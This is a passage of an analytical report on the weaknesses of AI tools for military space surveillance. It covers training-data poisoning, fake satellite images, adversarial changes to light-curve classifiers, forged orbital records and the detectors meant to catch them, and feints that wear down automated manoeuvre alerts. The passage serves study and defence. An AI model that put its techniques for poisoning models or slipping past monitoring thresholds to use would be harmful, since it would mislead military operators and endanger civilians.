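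Retraining a model on new pictures could let an opponent corrupt it. An opponent controls what stands on its own airfields, so it could park convincing dummy aircraft there for months. If analysts labelled the dummies as real and the developer added those pictures to the training data, the opponent would have poisoned the model without hacking into a computer. This scenario is conjecture, as is the Lieber Institute's suggestion that contaminated terrain data could cause surveillance models to misread a battlefield.

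Corrupted data can also enter through commercial suppliers, especially those that sell foundation models trained on huge amounts of public data. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, examine the use of such models for military surveillance and targeting. According to Defense One (2024), they argued that bad data would put more civilians at risk of becoming targets and that opponents could easily manipulate the models. The Pentagon has since made commercial language models available to its staff through its GenAI.mil platform.

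An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered data poisoning in its own systems. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab have published evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models. This claim seems to overstate the findings as ExecutiveGov describes them. The institute's study was a controlled experiment, and the Atlantic Council's researchers found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to Pravda, a pro-Russian network. A chatbot can cite a website it found through a search, so a citation doesn't prove the site was in its training data.

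Timing is another difficulty for the attacker. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* points out that poisoning happens long before anyone uses the model, which makes it attractive to states and hard for the law to regulate. But an opponent who plants a trigger years before a war can't be sure the model will still be in service when the war begins. Testing the trigger on a real airfield also risks revealing it.

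### Fake pictures and sound models

A model with no backdoor still gives a false answer if the image it receives is false. If someone pastes twelve fighters onto an image of an empty apron and the detector reports twelve fighters, the detector has worked correctly. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the US think tank IAPS, therefore lists misleading inputs, such as spoofed sensor data, separately from data poisoning. Clean training data doesn't protect against misleading inputs. Similarly, a correct orbit program gives wrong results if the orbital record it uses has been falsified.

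Several fake satellite images appeared during the 2026 Iran war. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), an AFP report, describes one posted by Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state. The image received millions of views, and the newspaper claimed it showed "completely destroyed" American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that it was an AI-altered version of a Google Earth image from the previous year, and that the base was in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in the same positions in both images.

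Another picture supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had attacked the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved its real aircraft elsewhere. The coordinates in the picture were gibberish, and AFP found an invisible watermark that identifies images made with Google's AI. Brady Africk, a researcher who works with public sources, told AFP that people seemed to have made other fakes by adding damage to genuine pictures by hand.

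These pictures were aimed at the public, and none of the cases in AFP's report involves a military feed. The US military could find out whether its radar was still standing by asking its own people at the base. A military also receives satellite pictures directly from its own satellites or from companies under contract. To plant a fake there, an attacker would have to break into that supply and match the time, viewing angle and shadows to the satellite's actual pass. The fake would also have to agree with other satellites' pictures of the same place. Chopra gives an example from Niger, where images online appeared to show the terminal at Niamey airport on fire. The satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help confirm that they were fake.

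Protecting the feed against tampering doesn't guarantee that its images are real. In a talk reported in SC Media's *'The Flip'*, Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who worked in intelligence and cyber operations, said, "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true." A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a file since its source signed it, but a fake signed at the source would pass the same check.

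O'Brien considers false data from outside a bigger threat than the theft of secrets. She cited a count by Cyabra, a company she advises, of 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content posted in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran. The count does not show whether any military believed the content.

### More data, more exposure

If a military's software reads social media, an opponent can plant fakes there instead of in the image feed. Bresnick and Probasco argue that more data generally makes a decision support system more useful but also more exposed. Armed forces and intelligence agencies control some of the data, such as the output of their own sensors and reports from their agents. But the benefits of more data create pressure to add commercial and public sources, which are easier for an opponent to reach. AI also makes it cheap to produce forged documents and synthetic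 pictures to plant in those sources.

Bresnick and Probasco give the example of an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data that led analysts to believe a Chinese commercial vessel was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. They present this as a danger of combining very different sources, not as an attack, but it suggests that deliberately planted data could also bring a military close to acting on a false conclusion.

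The more sources a system uses, the more likely it is to take in planted data. If each source has a 1% chance of containing planted data, and the chances are independent, a system with ten sources has about a 10% chance of taking in some of it. With 100 sources, the chance is 63%. But extra sources can also help expose planted data if they are independent of each other. If 20 accounts repost one fake picture, software that counts them as 20 separate sources will wrongly rate the picture as more credible.

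Bresnick and Probasco also warn that an attacker who wants only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation. One reason is that soldiers and civilians often use the same data. False ship positions meant to confuse a navy, for instance, could also mislead a tanker's crew. The Lieber Institute contrasts poisoning data with poisoning an armoured vehicle's petrol, which would have few consequences for civilians.

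The misled weapon may also hit someone else. If poisoned data made a system label ordinary lorries as missile launchers, the opponent would waste missiles on the lorries and kill their drivers. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on the law of war, proposes that legal responsibility should pass to whoever deceived the system if the harm was foreseeable. Under that test, it could matter whether the attacker made launchers look like empty ground or like lorries.

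The obvious defense is to rely on sources that the government controls. Corrupting these is much harder than posting a picture online, because an opponent must break into a protected network, recruit an insider or stage something for the sensors to record. Developers can also retrain and test a model on a controlled set of clean images. A military could still use public data for leads but require confirmation from its own sensors before anyone acts.

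But keeping intruders out does not make the data correct. In February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. According to *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026), a preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to outdated data in a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. As far as is known, nobody had tampered with the record. The school had long been clearly separate from the military compound next door, so a check against recent outside sources might have exposed the mistake.

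## Can AI misidentify or lose an object in orbit?

The strike on the school in Minab was traced to a wrong entry in a database, and a catalogue of objects in orbit can contain wrong entries too. An opponent could make a satellite resemble debris, alter the brightness data that a model uses to identify it, or forge the record of its orbit. Researchers have tried altering brightness data and forging orbital records in computer experiments, with some success. These experiments used recorded or published data and did not attack a satellite or a military tracking network.

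### What a point of light reveals

Most objects in orbit are too small or too far away for a telescope on the ground to show their shape. The telescope can still record a light curve, which tracks an object's brightness over time. The brightness changes as the object turns and different surfaces face the Sun and the observer. A flat solar panel, for example, looks bright at some angles and almost disappears when edge-on. The pattern often repeats with each turn.

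*Machine learning-based classification for Single Photon Space Debris Light Curves* (Trummer, Reza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TOPEX/Poseidon, a dead satellite that turned once every 10.7 seconds in 2016. Its light curve shows a main peak followed by a smaller one, probably from two different surfaces. Some recordings also contain glints, which are very short flashes from a smooth surface reflecting the Sun straight at the telescope.

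Brightness also says something about size:

brightness ∝ A × ρ × F(φ) / R²

Here A is the area the object presents, ρ is the share of light it reflects, and R is its distance. F(φ) describes the effect of φ, the angle between the Sun and the telescope as seen from the object. R and φ are known from the orbit, so we can find only the product A × ρ from the measurements, not A or ρ separately.

Kyselica, Hrobár and colleagues (2025), in *LCDC*, estimated that the area of a used Atlas 2AS upper stage, multiplied by the fraction of light it reflects, is 3.63 square metres. They assumed that the stage reflects 17.5% of the light, which gives an area of 20.7 square metres and, if it were a sphere, a diameter of 5.1 metres. If it reflected 35%, the diameter would be 3.6 metres. A satellite's owner can therefore distort estimates of its size by choosing its coating, without altering anyone's data.

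### Mistakes without an attacker

Models that classify light curves make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. Kyselica and colleagues built a test called RoBo6 from the light curves of six types of used rocket stage. The best of five models identified the type correctly 72.5% of the time.

The test was also fairly lenient because its recordings, though new, could show the same individual rocket stages as the training data. More than 60% of the recordings of China's CZ-3B stages were of just 14 objects. A model that has learned to recognise those 14 may do worse on another stage of the same type.

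Trummer and colleagues reported an accuracy of up to 90.7% when sorting objects into five families. However, they had chosen 852 clear recordings from a collection of more than 6,500, and two satellites supplied almost a third of the recordings for that task.

Good training data is scarce. *Development of a High Fidelity Simulator for Generalised Photometric Based Space Object Classification* (2020) notes that light curves are hard to obtain and hard to label, because nobody knows the characteristics of many objects. Researchers often simulate them. Adriano, Scott and Lashgarian Azad (2024), in *Extreme Gradient Boosting and Deep Learning Models*, simulated rods, panels, boxes, dishes and cones, and their best network identified the shape of tumbling pieces with 95% accuracy. But they made every dish shiny and gave every rod, box and cone a duller finish. The network may have learned the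 finish as well as the shape, in which case it could misidentify a shiny rod.

### Matching a track to the catalogue

A light curve is of little use unless trackers know which object it belongs to. When software compares a new track with the predictions in the catalogue, it has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. A simple rule divides the gap by the expected error:

d = |measured position − predicted position| / expected error

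The software might accept a match if d is below 3. This is ordinary statistics and needs no machine learning.

The expected error varies greatly between objects. Chen's (2026) master's thesis, *TLE Data Deception Attacks Against Satellite Ground Stations*, cites one method that kept the growth in prediction error to about 100 metres a day. For Starlink satellites, which manoeuvre frequently, another method had a typical error of just under 3 kilometres after 24 hours. With a limit of 3 times the expected error, the software would accept a gap of 300 metres after a day in the first case and almost 9 kilometres in the second. The small manoeuvre described earlier, which left a satellite about 2.6 kilometres from its predicted position after a day, would therefore prevent a match in the first case but not the second.

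If a track isn't matched to its known satellite, it looks like a new object, and the satellite seems to be missing. Analysts can compare the new object's light curve with the missing satellite's. If an opponent has misled the classifier as well, the satellite will be harder to find again.

### What the owner of a satellite can change

*Space Situational Awareness Warfare*, a paper by Eves published by King's College London, lists ways to make a satellite harder to track or identify. An owner can darken its surfaces, though this may disrupt its temperature control, as Starlink found when it tried to make a satellite less disruptive to astronomers. Materials that change colour with electric charge or temperature could darken the satellite only while a hostile telescope is pointed at it. Heat is harder to hide, because a satellite that keeps one side cold must release its heat in another direction,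 where a sensor in orbit could detect it.

A satellite could also use a spent rocket stage as a decoy by staying close to it. The atmosphere typically blurs a telescope's view by about one arcsecond, or 175 metres at geostationary distance, so two objects closer together than that can merge into one point of light. If the stage's visible area is 20 square metres and the satellite's is 1 square metre, and both are equally reflective, the satellite supplies only about 5% of the light. A classifier would probably label the point as a rocket stage. This is much harder to do in low orbit, because the same blur covers only about 5 metres at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. The satellite would also have to use fuel to stay close, because air drag and sunlight push the two objects apart.

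An owner could also set a working satellite tumbling so that it resembles debris, but the satellite would then struggle to point its antennas and instruments. Trackers could not treat every change in rotation as suspicious, because the rotation of dead objects can change too. Kyselica and colleagues followed a dead Delta 4 rocket stage whose rotation period fell from 273 seconds in 2015 to about 180 seconds in 2023, probably because of pressure from sunlight.

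These methods disguise only the opponent's own objects, but someone with access to the data could make any object, including one of the defender's satellites, appear to be something else.

| What the opponent changes | What it requires | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, size or coating | Control of the satellite | Wrong estimate of size or type |
| Rotation | Control of the satellite | A working satellite resembles debris |
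| Nearby or released objects | Control of the satellite or its rocket stage | Two objects look like one, or trackers have many new objects to follow |
| Brightness measurements | Access to a telescope's data | Wrong label for any object |
| Orbital records | Access to the publisher's or user's copy | Sensors and antennas point at the wrong place |
| Matching limits | Access to the tracking software | One object splits into two, or two merge |

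An unexpected manoeuvre can also break the match with the catalogue, and it requires only fuel.

### Attacks on brightness data

The clearest evidence that an attacker could fool a light-curve classifier comes from Adriano's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, *Investigating AI-Enabled Space Debris Characterization and Adversarial Resilience*. She computed changes to real light curves of satellites and debris, using gradient-based methods like those used on images.

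It was a transfer attack. The substitute was a fully convolutional network, which detects short patterns anywhere in a curve. The target combined the same kind of network with a long short-term memory network, which processes the curve in order and retains information from earlier points. The attacks computed on the substitute were highly effective against the target, and the similarity between the two models probably helped. Similarity may also have helped when researchers attacked GeoChat with substitutes that resembled part of it. A military classifier with a different design might be harder to fool.

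Adriano also tested two common filters as defences. A moving-average filter replaces each measurement with the average of itself and its neighbours, while a wavelet filter separates broad changes from fine detail and removes some of the detail. Neither was generally enough to defend against these attacks.

Suppose, for example, that the filter averages five measurements at a time. If the attacker's change switches direction with every measurement, the filter reduces it to a fifth of its strength. But if the change rises and falls smoothly over 50 measurements, about 98% of it remains. The filter also reduces a real glint lasting one measurement to a fifth of its strength. A stronger filter would remove more of the attack, but also more of the detail that identifies the object.

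The University of Waterloo has embargoed the full thesis for two years, and the public abstract gives neither success rates nor the size of the changes. The size matters because an attack that altered each measurement by 1% could pass for noise, while one that altered it by 50% might be obvious to an analyst. A short light curve also gives an attacker fewer values to change than an image does. In the simple model used earlier, a coordinated change to 10,000 pixels was 100 times as powerful as random noise. A coordinated change to 300 measurements, the number in each light curve that Adriano and her colleagues had simulated a year earlier, would be only about 17 times as powerful.

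Adriano altered data rather than a physical satellite. To achieve the same effect physically, an attacker would have to make a satellite brighten and dim by computed amounts at the right moments. Colour-changing panels might do this in principle, but telescopes in different places would see different sides of the satellite, and the atmosphere would add flicker. An attacker with access to the telescope's data would avoid both problems.

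In some cases, an opponent may already run the telescope that collects the training data. The real light curves in the thesis came from the Mini-MegaTORTORA database, which is the largest public source and belongs to Russia's Kazan Federal University. In January 2025, it contained 534,604 recordings of 15,825 objects, according to Kyselica and colleagues. The other public catalogue they describe covers 791 objects, so it could help check at most 5% of those in the Russian database. Nobody is known to have tampered with the Russian data. But if a military trained a classifier on it, a possible opponent could alter the training data without breaking into anything. The US military probably doesn't need the database because it has its own telescopes.

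### Forged orbital records

An attacker can also falsify a satellite's orbital data instead of its brightness data. A two-line element set (TLE) gives the tilt of the satellite's orbit, the number of orbits it completes each day and a few other values. A standard program called SGP4 uses these values to predict where the satellite will be.

The format has no digital signature. Its only check is a digit at the end of each line that catches copying errors, and anyone can recalculate it. An attacker who intercepts the records on their way to a ground station, or can write to the station's store, could therefore replace them with forged ones. Chen argues that most stations would use a forged record without checking that it is physically plausible.

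A small error may be enough to lose a satellite. A telescope with a one-degree field of view covers about 17 kilometres at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. If the forged record puts the satellite 10 kilometres to one side of its true position, the satellite will be outside the picture. A ground station with a narrow antenna beam would lose the signal in the same way.

Chen simulated an attacker who hides a real change of orbit. He took published Starlink records that looked unusual and replaced some of their values with normal ones from earlier records, so each satellite appeared to be where it belonged. He then tested a three-stage defence. The first stage learns which combinations of orbital values are common and flags unlikely ones. The second looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, and the third groups suspicious records that resemble one another.

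The test covered 6,186 records, of which 120 were forged. The defence detected 93 of the forgeries (77.5%) and missed 27. With so few forgeries, the results are compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 69% to 84%.

A real attack's chance of success could be higher or lower than the remaining 22.5%. A careful attacker could build a copy of the defence, try many forgeries on it and send only one that passes, which would raise the chance, perhaps a great deal. But hiding a satellite for several days requires a series of forged records. If each had an independent 22.5% chance of passing, three in a row would get through only about 1% of the time. The true figure is likely to be higher, because forgeries made by the same method probably pass or fail for the same reasons.

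The forgeries may also have been easier to detect than a skilled attacker's. The algorithm in the thesis replaces only three values: the orbit's tilt, its period and the direction its plane faces. If the other values stay the same, they may no longer be consistent with the altered ones.

One of the physical checks probably adds little. It compares the satellite's orbital period with the period expected from the size of its orbit, but a TLE does not include the size. As the thesis describes it, the software calculates the size from the number of orbits per day, which also determines the period. The two periods should therefore agree even in a forged record.

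The results also omit the false-alarm rate. In a separate analysis of Starlink records from December 2025, the system flagged an average of 2.9% of records when it compared them with the previous five days, and 4.4% when it used the previous ten. If those records were genuine and the same rates applied to the roughly 6,000 genuine records in the main test, the 93 detected forgeries would come with about 180 to 270 false alarms. Only 26% to 34% of alerts, or about one in three or four, would be forgeries.

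The thesis also describes its data inconsistently. The abstract mentions 8,500 Starlink records over three months, while the data chapter describes 8,451 from a single day. The defence is meant to catch records that don't follow from a satellite's earlier ones, and a single day of data offers little opportunity to check for that.

An earlier study, *On detecting deception in space situational awareness* (Pavur and Martinovic, 2021), considers falsification by the organisation that publishes the catalogue, which doesn't need to break in. It could, for instance, pass off a reconnaissance satellite as debris. Most satellite operators have no sensors of their own, so they would have to trust the catalogue. A digital signature would not expose the deception, just as it would not expose an image faked at its source. According to Chen, the study's detector used only public TLEs and identified 90%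 to 98% of simulated deceptions. This result is not directly comparable with that of Chen's defence, which faced a different attack. A satellite disguised as debris has to maintain the disguise for months, which gives a detector more chances to pick up a manoeuvre that debris could not make.

Anyone with a suitable telescope or radar can also check an orbital record (TLE) by observing whether the satellite is where the record predicts. The US Space Force calculates orbits from its own network's observations, so it is much less exposed to forged TLEs than a station that downloads them. To mislead the Space Force, an opponent would have to corrupt the observations or the software that processes them.

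### Corrupting the tracking network

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, describes such attacks in SPARTA, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking space systems. The relevant entry, under *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys (CCD)* (2025), covers false radar or telescope data, tracks with altered times, and tampering with the settings that match tracks to objects.

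If an attacker lowered the limit in the matching rule above from 3 to 0.5, many ordinary observations would no longer match their satellites, and the catalogue would fill with objects that seemed new. If the attacker raised it to 30, the software might assign one satellite's observations to its neighbour. The orbit program would then fit a single path to two objects and could lose both.

The entry also describes flooding AI models with ambiguous or specially designed inputs, which would cause errors and use up analysts' time. Suppose a model normally raises 20 alerts a day and analysts can check 50. If an attacker adds 200 convincing false alerts, analysts can check only 50 of 220, so a real alert has a 23% chance of being checked that day. Analysts could then miss a manoeuvre even if the model detects it. The Aerospace Corporation notes that corrupting a tracking network can affect what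 operators know about many satellites at once, whereas deception aboard a spacecraft usually affects only that spacecraft.

SPARTA gives the technique notional risk scores of 11, 5 and 5 for space systems of high, medium and low criticality. The scores are judgements about likelihood and harm, not measurements of how often such attacks have occurred.

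## Can a satellite hide a hostile manoeuvre from automated alerts?

A satellite's owner can mislead trackers by choosing when and how the satellite moves, without forging an orbital record. Small, routine-looking burns can put it in position for a quick attack, and repeated false approaches can use up the time a defender can stay on alert. Published alert software detects real approaches in past data but can't reliably distinguish hostile approaches from friendly ones, and none of the tests on past data included an attack.

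### Learning a satellite's routine

Most working satellites are predictable. In geostationary orbit, the pull of the Sun and Moon slowly moves a satellite out of position, so its operator fires the engine on a regular schedule to bring it back. This is called station-keeping. Trackers call a satellite's overall routine its pattern of life.

*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes a 2024 competition in which entrants trained models to recognise such routines. The dataset contained 2,402 real and simulated trajectories, each giving a satellite's position every two hours for six months. The models had to detect when a satellite's behaviour changed and identify whether it was station-keeping and, if so, with what kind of engine.

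Developers often use an autoencoder to flag departures from a satellite's routine. This is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. If it trains only on the satellite's past orbits, it learns to rebuild those well. When the satellite does something new, the network rebuilds the data less accurately, and the software raises an alert if the error passes a threshold.

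### Russian satellites before the invasion of Ukraine

*Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger, 2025) used this method to look for unusual behaviour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The study trained a separate autoencoder for each of 2,544 Russian objects, excluding known debris, on the object's public TLEs from August 2017 to August 2021. The software flagged a record if any of six orbital values looked abnormal.

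| Period | Share of records flagged |
|---|---|
| February to August 2021 | 0.19% |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 3.01% |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | 27.83% |

The researchers concluded that Russian activity in orbit had changed significantly in the six months before the invasion, and that similar changes could warn of future wars. Communications satellites and objects of unknown purpose had the most flags.

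But the method may explain much of the rise. The autoencoders had trained on the first period in the table, so they should reproduce those records better than later ones. The number of flags jumped from 671 in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, the first full month after the training data ended. Orbits also drift naturally, and rising solar activity in these years increased air drag in low orbit, so new records would have looked less and less like the training data even if Russia had changed nothing. Most of the 2,544 objects were probably dead, because Russia had only a couple of hundred working satellites. Running the same test on another country's satellites, or on a year without an invasion, would help settle the question, but the study does neither.

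One of the study's own examples points to the same problem. SamSat-218D, a small teaching satellite built by a Russian university, caused most of the flags in one category. Its number of orbits per day rose quickly just before the invasion, and the flags fell steeply in March 2022. A satellite falling out of orbit would produce the same pattern, because it circles faster as it sinks and its records end when it burns up.

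The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how well the software detects real manoeuvres. The researchers had no list of these to test against, so they measured how closely the software's results matched those of a simple statistical rule for outliers. Their autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.764, barely above the 0.758 of isolation forest, a much simpler method.

Even well-tested alert software might come to treat frequent manoeuvres as normal if it were retrained on recent data and a satellite manoeuvred slightly more often each month. The satellite's owner could then hide an important manoeuvre among the routine ones.

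### Losing track after a manoeuvre

Manoeuvres cause trouble for trackers even when nobody intends to deceive them. In 2023, Oltrogge, Cornelius and colleagues, in *Addressing the Debilitating Effects of Maneuvers on SSA Accuracy and Timeliness*, examined how tracking software copes with them. (SSA stands for space situational awareness, the tracking of objects in orbit.)

Batch least squares, a common method of estimating orbits, finds the single orbit that best fits several days of observations and assumes that the engine stayed off throughout. If a satellite manoeuvres on the fifth of nine days, the observations come from two different orbits, and the estimate matches neither. The error persists until enough of the observations from before the manoeuvre have dropped out of the calculation. A sequential filter recovers sooner because it updates its estimate with each new observation.

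In one example from geostationary orbit, the batch method took more than two days to recover. Oltrogge and his co-authors say they have often seen delays of up to five days, with errors of 100 to 1,000 kilometres. Several of them work for COMSPOC, a company that sells tracking software based on a sequential filter, so they have an interest in the comparison. But Breaking Defense's *Space moves* (2023) reports that senior Space Force officials had acknowledged that their tracking systems were "lagging". It also reports COMSPOC's claim that, after one manoeuvre, a satellite was more than 5,000 kilometres from where military trackers expected it.

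A tiny burn can change the risk of collision when two satellites are about to pass close to each other. In February 2009, the communications satellite Iridium 33 collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian satellite. About ten hours earlier, Iridium 33 had made two routine burns that each changed its speed by 2 millimetres per second. When Oltrogge and colleagues reconstructed the event without those burns, the predicted miss distance was 230 metres and the calculated collision risk was practically zero. With the burns included, the distance fell to 45 metres and the risk rose to about one in a thousand.

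Frequent manoeuvres are a bigger problem. Luch, a Russian satellite that collects signals intelligence, parks beside commercial satellites in geostationary orbit and typically manoeuvres twice a day. Software that needs two days to recover from one burn would never recover before the next. On 8 October 2021, Luch changed its speed by 0.441 metres per second near Intelsat 33E. A further change of 0.071 metres per second in the right direction would have put it on a collision course. An alert triggered by unusually large burns might well miss one that is only 16% larger than a burn Luch had made before.

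### A game between two satellites

An opponent who knows how an alert works can plan around it. *Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory* (He, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game between Red, a satellite that may attack by collision, and Blue, its possible target. At some point, war begins and Red receives an order to attack. Red does not know in advance when the order will come, and Blue can learn of it only by watching how Red moves.

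Red has limited fuel, measured as the total change of speed it can make, and can use only part of it in any short period. Blue cannot manoeuvre in the model, but it can go on alert for a limited total time. Being on alert represents evasive action or something similar.

In one version of the model, the chance that a collision attack succeeds is the share of the last β hours in which Blue was not on alert. If β is six hours and Blue has been on alert for the last three, the chance is 50%. Red's payoff from a collision after the order is:

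payoff = M × D × P

Here M is the chance just described, D falls as Red takes longer to attack after the order, and P falls as Red spends more time close to Blue. Without P, Red could park beside Blue until the alert budget ran out. He and his co-authors suggest that countries avoid this because it would raise political tensions. Luch has repeatedly parked beside commercial satellites, which suggests that the political consequences are sometimes small.

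Blue chooses its alert rule first, and Red plans its moves knowing the rule. This assumption is plausible because Red could learn much of the rule by making small approaches and watching how Blue reacts.

Red can disguise an attack by first making a harmless-looking manoeuvre that gives it a good chance to strike later. It can also provoke false alarms before the war, so that Blue wastes its alert time. In either case, Red benefits from behaving much the same before and after the order to attack, because Blue would recognise a sudden change as the start of the war.

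Blue's simplest rule is to go on alert whenever Red comes within a certain distance, but He and colleagues call this rule "easily tricked". *Hostile Intent Probability Engine* (Christopherson, Kardas and colleagues, 2026), a student project published by US Space Command, nevertheless uses a sphere around the target as its trigger, partly because operators can easily understand it. A second rule is to go on alert only if Red's current path leads to a collision, but the alert may come too late if Red makes its final burn minutes before impact. The third and most demanding rule is to take into account where Red could go next.

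He and colleagues have not solved the game numerically, so they give no estimate of how often a disguised attack or a feint would work. The game also covers only collisions, whereas a hostile satellite might jam signals from a distance. *Robust Game-theoretic Motion Planning over Extended Time Horizons* (2026) models a jammer that must keep its chance of detection below a limit. Using its engine raises that chance, so the jammer has a reason to manoeuvre gently.

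### The shortest time to intercept

The third rule is based on how quickly Red could hit Blue if it made the best possible burn. A computer picks a departure time and an arrival time, and works out where Red will be at departure and where Blue will be at arrival. It then solves Lambert's problem, which means finding the orbit that connects two points in a given time. Red's engine must supply the change of velocity, Δv, between its current speed and direction and those it needs to enter that orbit.

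The computer repeats this for many pairs of times over the next day. It discards any route that needs more Δv than Red is thought to have, and keeps the shortest flight time:

T = min (t′ − t), subject to Δv(t, t′) ≤ v

t is the departure time, t′ is the arrival time and v is the assumed limit. The researchers set v at 500 metres per second, roughly what a geostationary satellite uses for ten years of station-keeping.

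When a new TLE for Red arrives, the software calculates T twice, once from the old record and once from the new one. It then combines them into what the study calls an intent score:

intent = T(old) / (T(old) + T(new))

A score of 0.5 means nothing has changed. If a manoeuvre cuts the shortest time from 22 minutes to one minute, the score is 22/23, or 0.96.

Because the score measures relative change, an opponent could avoid a high score by approaching in small steps. Suppose Red starts 20 hours from Blue by this measure and cuts the time by 20% in each of ten manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre scores only 0.56, but Red ends up about two hours away. A single manoeuvre with the same result would have scored 0.90. Blue could detect this approach by also comparing new records with much older ones, or by tracking the time itself instead of the ratio.

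### Tests on past approaches

The researchers tested the score on three real encounters:

| Approaching satellite | Other satellite | Highest score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTV-1, a Japanese cargo craft | International Space Station | 0.96 | It delivered supplies in September 2009 |
| Russia's Kosmos 2542 and 2543 | USA-245, a US reconnaissance satellite | 0.91 | They stayed near it in January 2020 but did not attack |
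| China's Shijian-25 | China's Shijian-21 | 0.78 to 0.91 | The two met in mid-2025 |

The cargo delivery had the highest score that the study reports consistently, as it gives three different peaks for the Chinese encounter (0.78, 0.80 and 0.91). The study describes scores near 1 as a sign of a likely hostile manoeuvre, but HTV-1 was an invited visitor. Its score was high because it was getting into position to reach the station quickly, as it would for either a delivery or an attack.

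In the Russian case, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.91 in about two days, although the satellites stayed roughly 370 kilometres apart and no manoeuvre was on record. The method may have detected a burn that others had missed, but errors in the TLEs could also explain the rise. The study has no independent record of the satellites' burns to show which explanation is correct.

The alert can also come late, because the software has to wait for a new TLE. HTV-1 reached a point five kilometres behind the station at 13:59 on 17 September. The score of 0.96 came more than four hours later, at 18:08, and the station's robotic arm caught the craft at 19:51. An attacker that needed only minutes could have struck before the alert.

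All three encounters were already known to be close approaches. The score wasn't run on ordinary neighbouring satellites, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. None of the three encounters was an attack, so the results also can't show whether hostile approaches score higher than friendly ones.

### When friendly and hostile approaches look the same

A larger test suggests that software can distinguish close approaches from most ordinary traffic, but not from friendly formation flying. *PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) compared 11 documented approaches by Russian inspection satellites with several kinds of harmless movement. A method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen approach above a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing would score 0.5.

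A standard method that analyses one satellite at a time scored 0.228, well below chance. The target of an approach often does nothing unusual, while satellites doing routine station-keeping can look suspicious. PairWatch, the researchers' own model, analyses pairs of satellites and tracks changes in their relative speed and the distance between them. It scored 0.874 overall, and ranked all 11 approaches above all 82 examples of station-keeping and other routine traffic.

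The exception was a pair of German radar satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, which fly in formation and come within about 120 metres of each other. PairWatch and the other neural networks in the test scored only about 0.60 on this pair. The two satellites repeatedly close in and move apart, as an inspector satellite does. Kwon and Yoon conclude that the two cases differ only in the purpose of the mission, which orbital data do not contain.

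The perfect result against routine traffic is also less certain than it looks. It rests on only 11 approaches, so it is compatible with missing up to about a quarter of future ones. The researchers report that it held in all 1,000 random resamplings of their data, but resampling could not have produced an overlap, because every approach already ranked above every harmless case.

The simulated approaches used in training also show a satellite staying near its target for a long time, whereas a collision attack might look more like a single fast pass. PairWatch ignores the distance itself, because an opponent could wait at a normal-looking distance before closing in.

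### How feints use up alert time

An opponent may not need to hide at all if it can make the alert too expensive to use. Suppose Blue can afford 72 hours of alert in a month and goes on alert whenever Red's shortest time to intercept is below 12 hours. Red makes ten feints. Each keeps it below the threshold for six hours before it backs away, which leaves Blue with:

72 − (10 × 6) = 12 hours

Now suppose that a real attack crosses the threshold 12 hours before impact, and that Blue needs six hours of continuous alert to be safe. Blue's remaining 12 hours of alert are just enough to last until impact. But if Red makes one more feint first, Blue has only six hours left, so its alert runs out six hours before impact and gives no protection when Red arrives.

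Blue could choose a stricter threshold and go on alert only when the shortest time falls below three hours. If each feint stays below that mark for just one hour, ten feints leave:

72 − (10 × 1) = 62 hours

The drawback is a later warning. A real attack now triggers the alert only three hours before impact, which is half the time Blue needs. Under the rule in He and colleagues' model, this gives the attack a 50% chance of success.

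| Alert when time to intercept is below | Alert time left after 10 feints | Warning before impact | Attack succeeds after 10 feints | Attack succeeds after 11 feints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 0% | 100% |
| 3 hours | 62 hours | 3 hours | 50% | 50% |

The looser threshold works better until the feints have nearly exhausted the budget, and then it fails completely. Blue could save its last six hours for the end of an approach, but it would have to guess which approach was real. He and colleagues suggest that Blue might combine several rules and add some randomness, so Red can't predict exactly what will trigger an alert.

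Feints also use up Red's fuel. If each one took 10 metres per second of Δv, ten would use a fifth of a 500-metre-per-second Δv budget. Red could also defeat the stricter threshold by coming closer and staying longer, but that would probably take more fuel and could provoke a response before Red was ready to attack. A feint may help Red even if Blue has plenty of alert time left, because officers who have watched ten approaches end harmlessly may be slower to react to the eleventh.

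## What changes when the AI runs on the satellite?

If the AI runs on the satellite and discards pictures, an analyst who doubts an alert may have no picture to check. She usually can check when the software runs on the ground, because the picture is already there. In a computer test, a painted pattern two kilometres wide made a copy of an onboard cloud detector reject most clear scenes. Models in orbit also have to be smaller and take longer to repair, but they are harder for an intruder to reach.

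### Why operators process images in orbit

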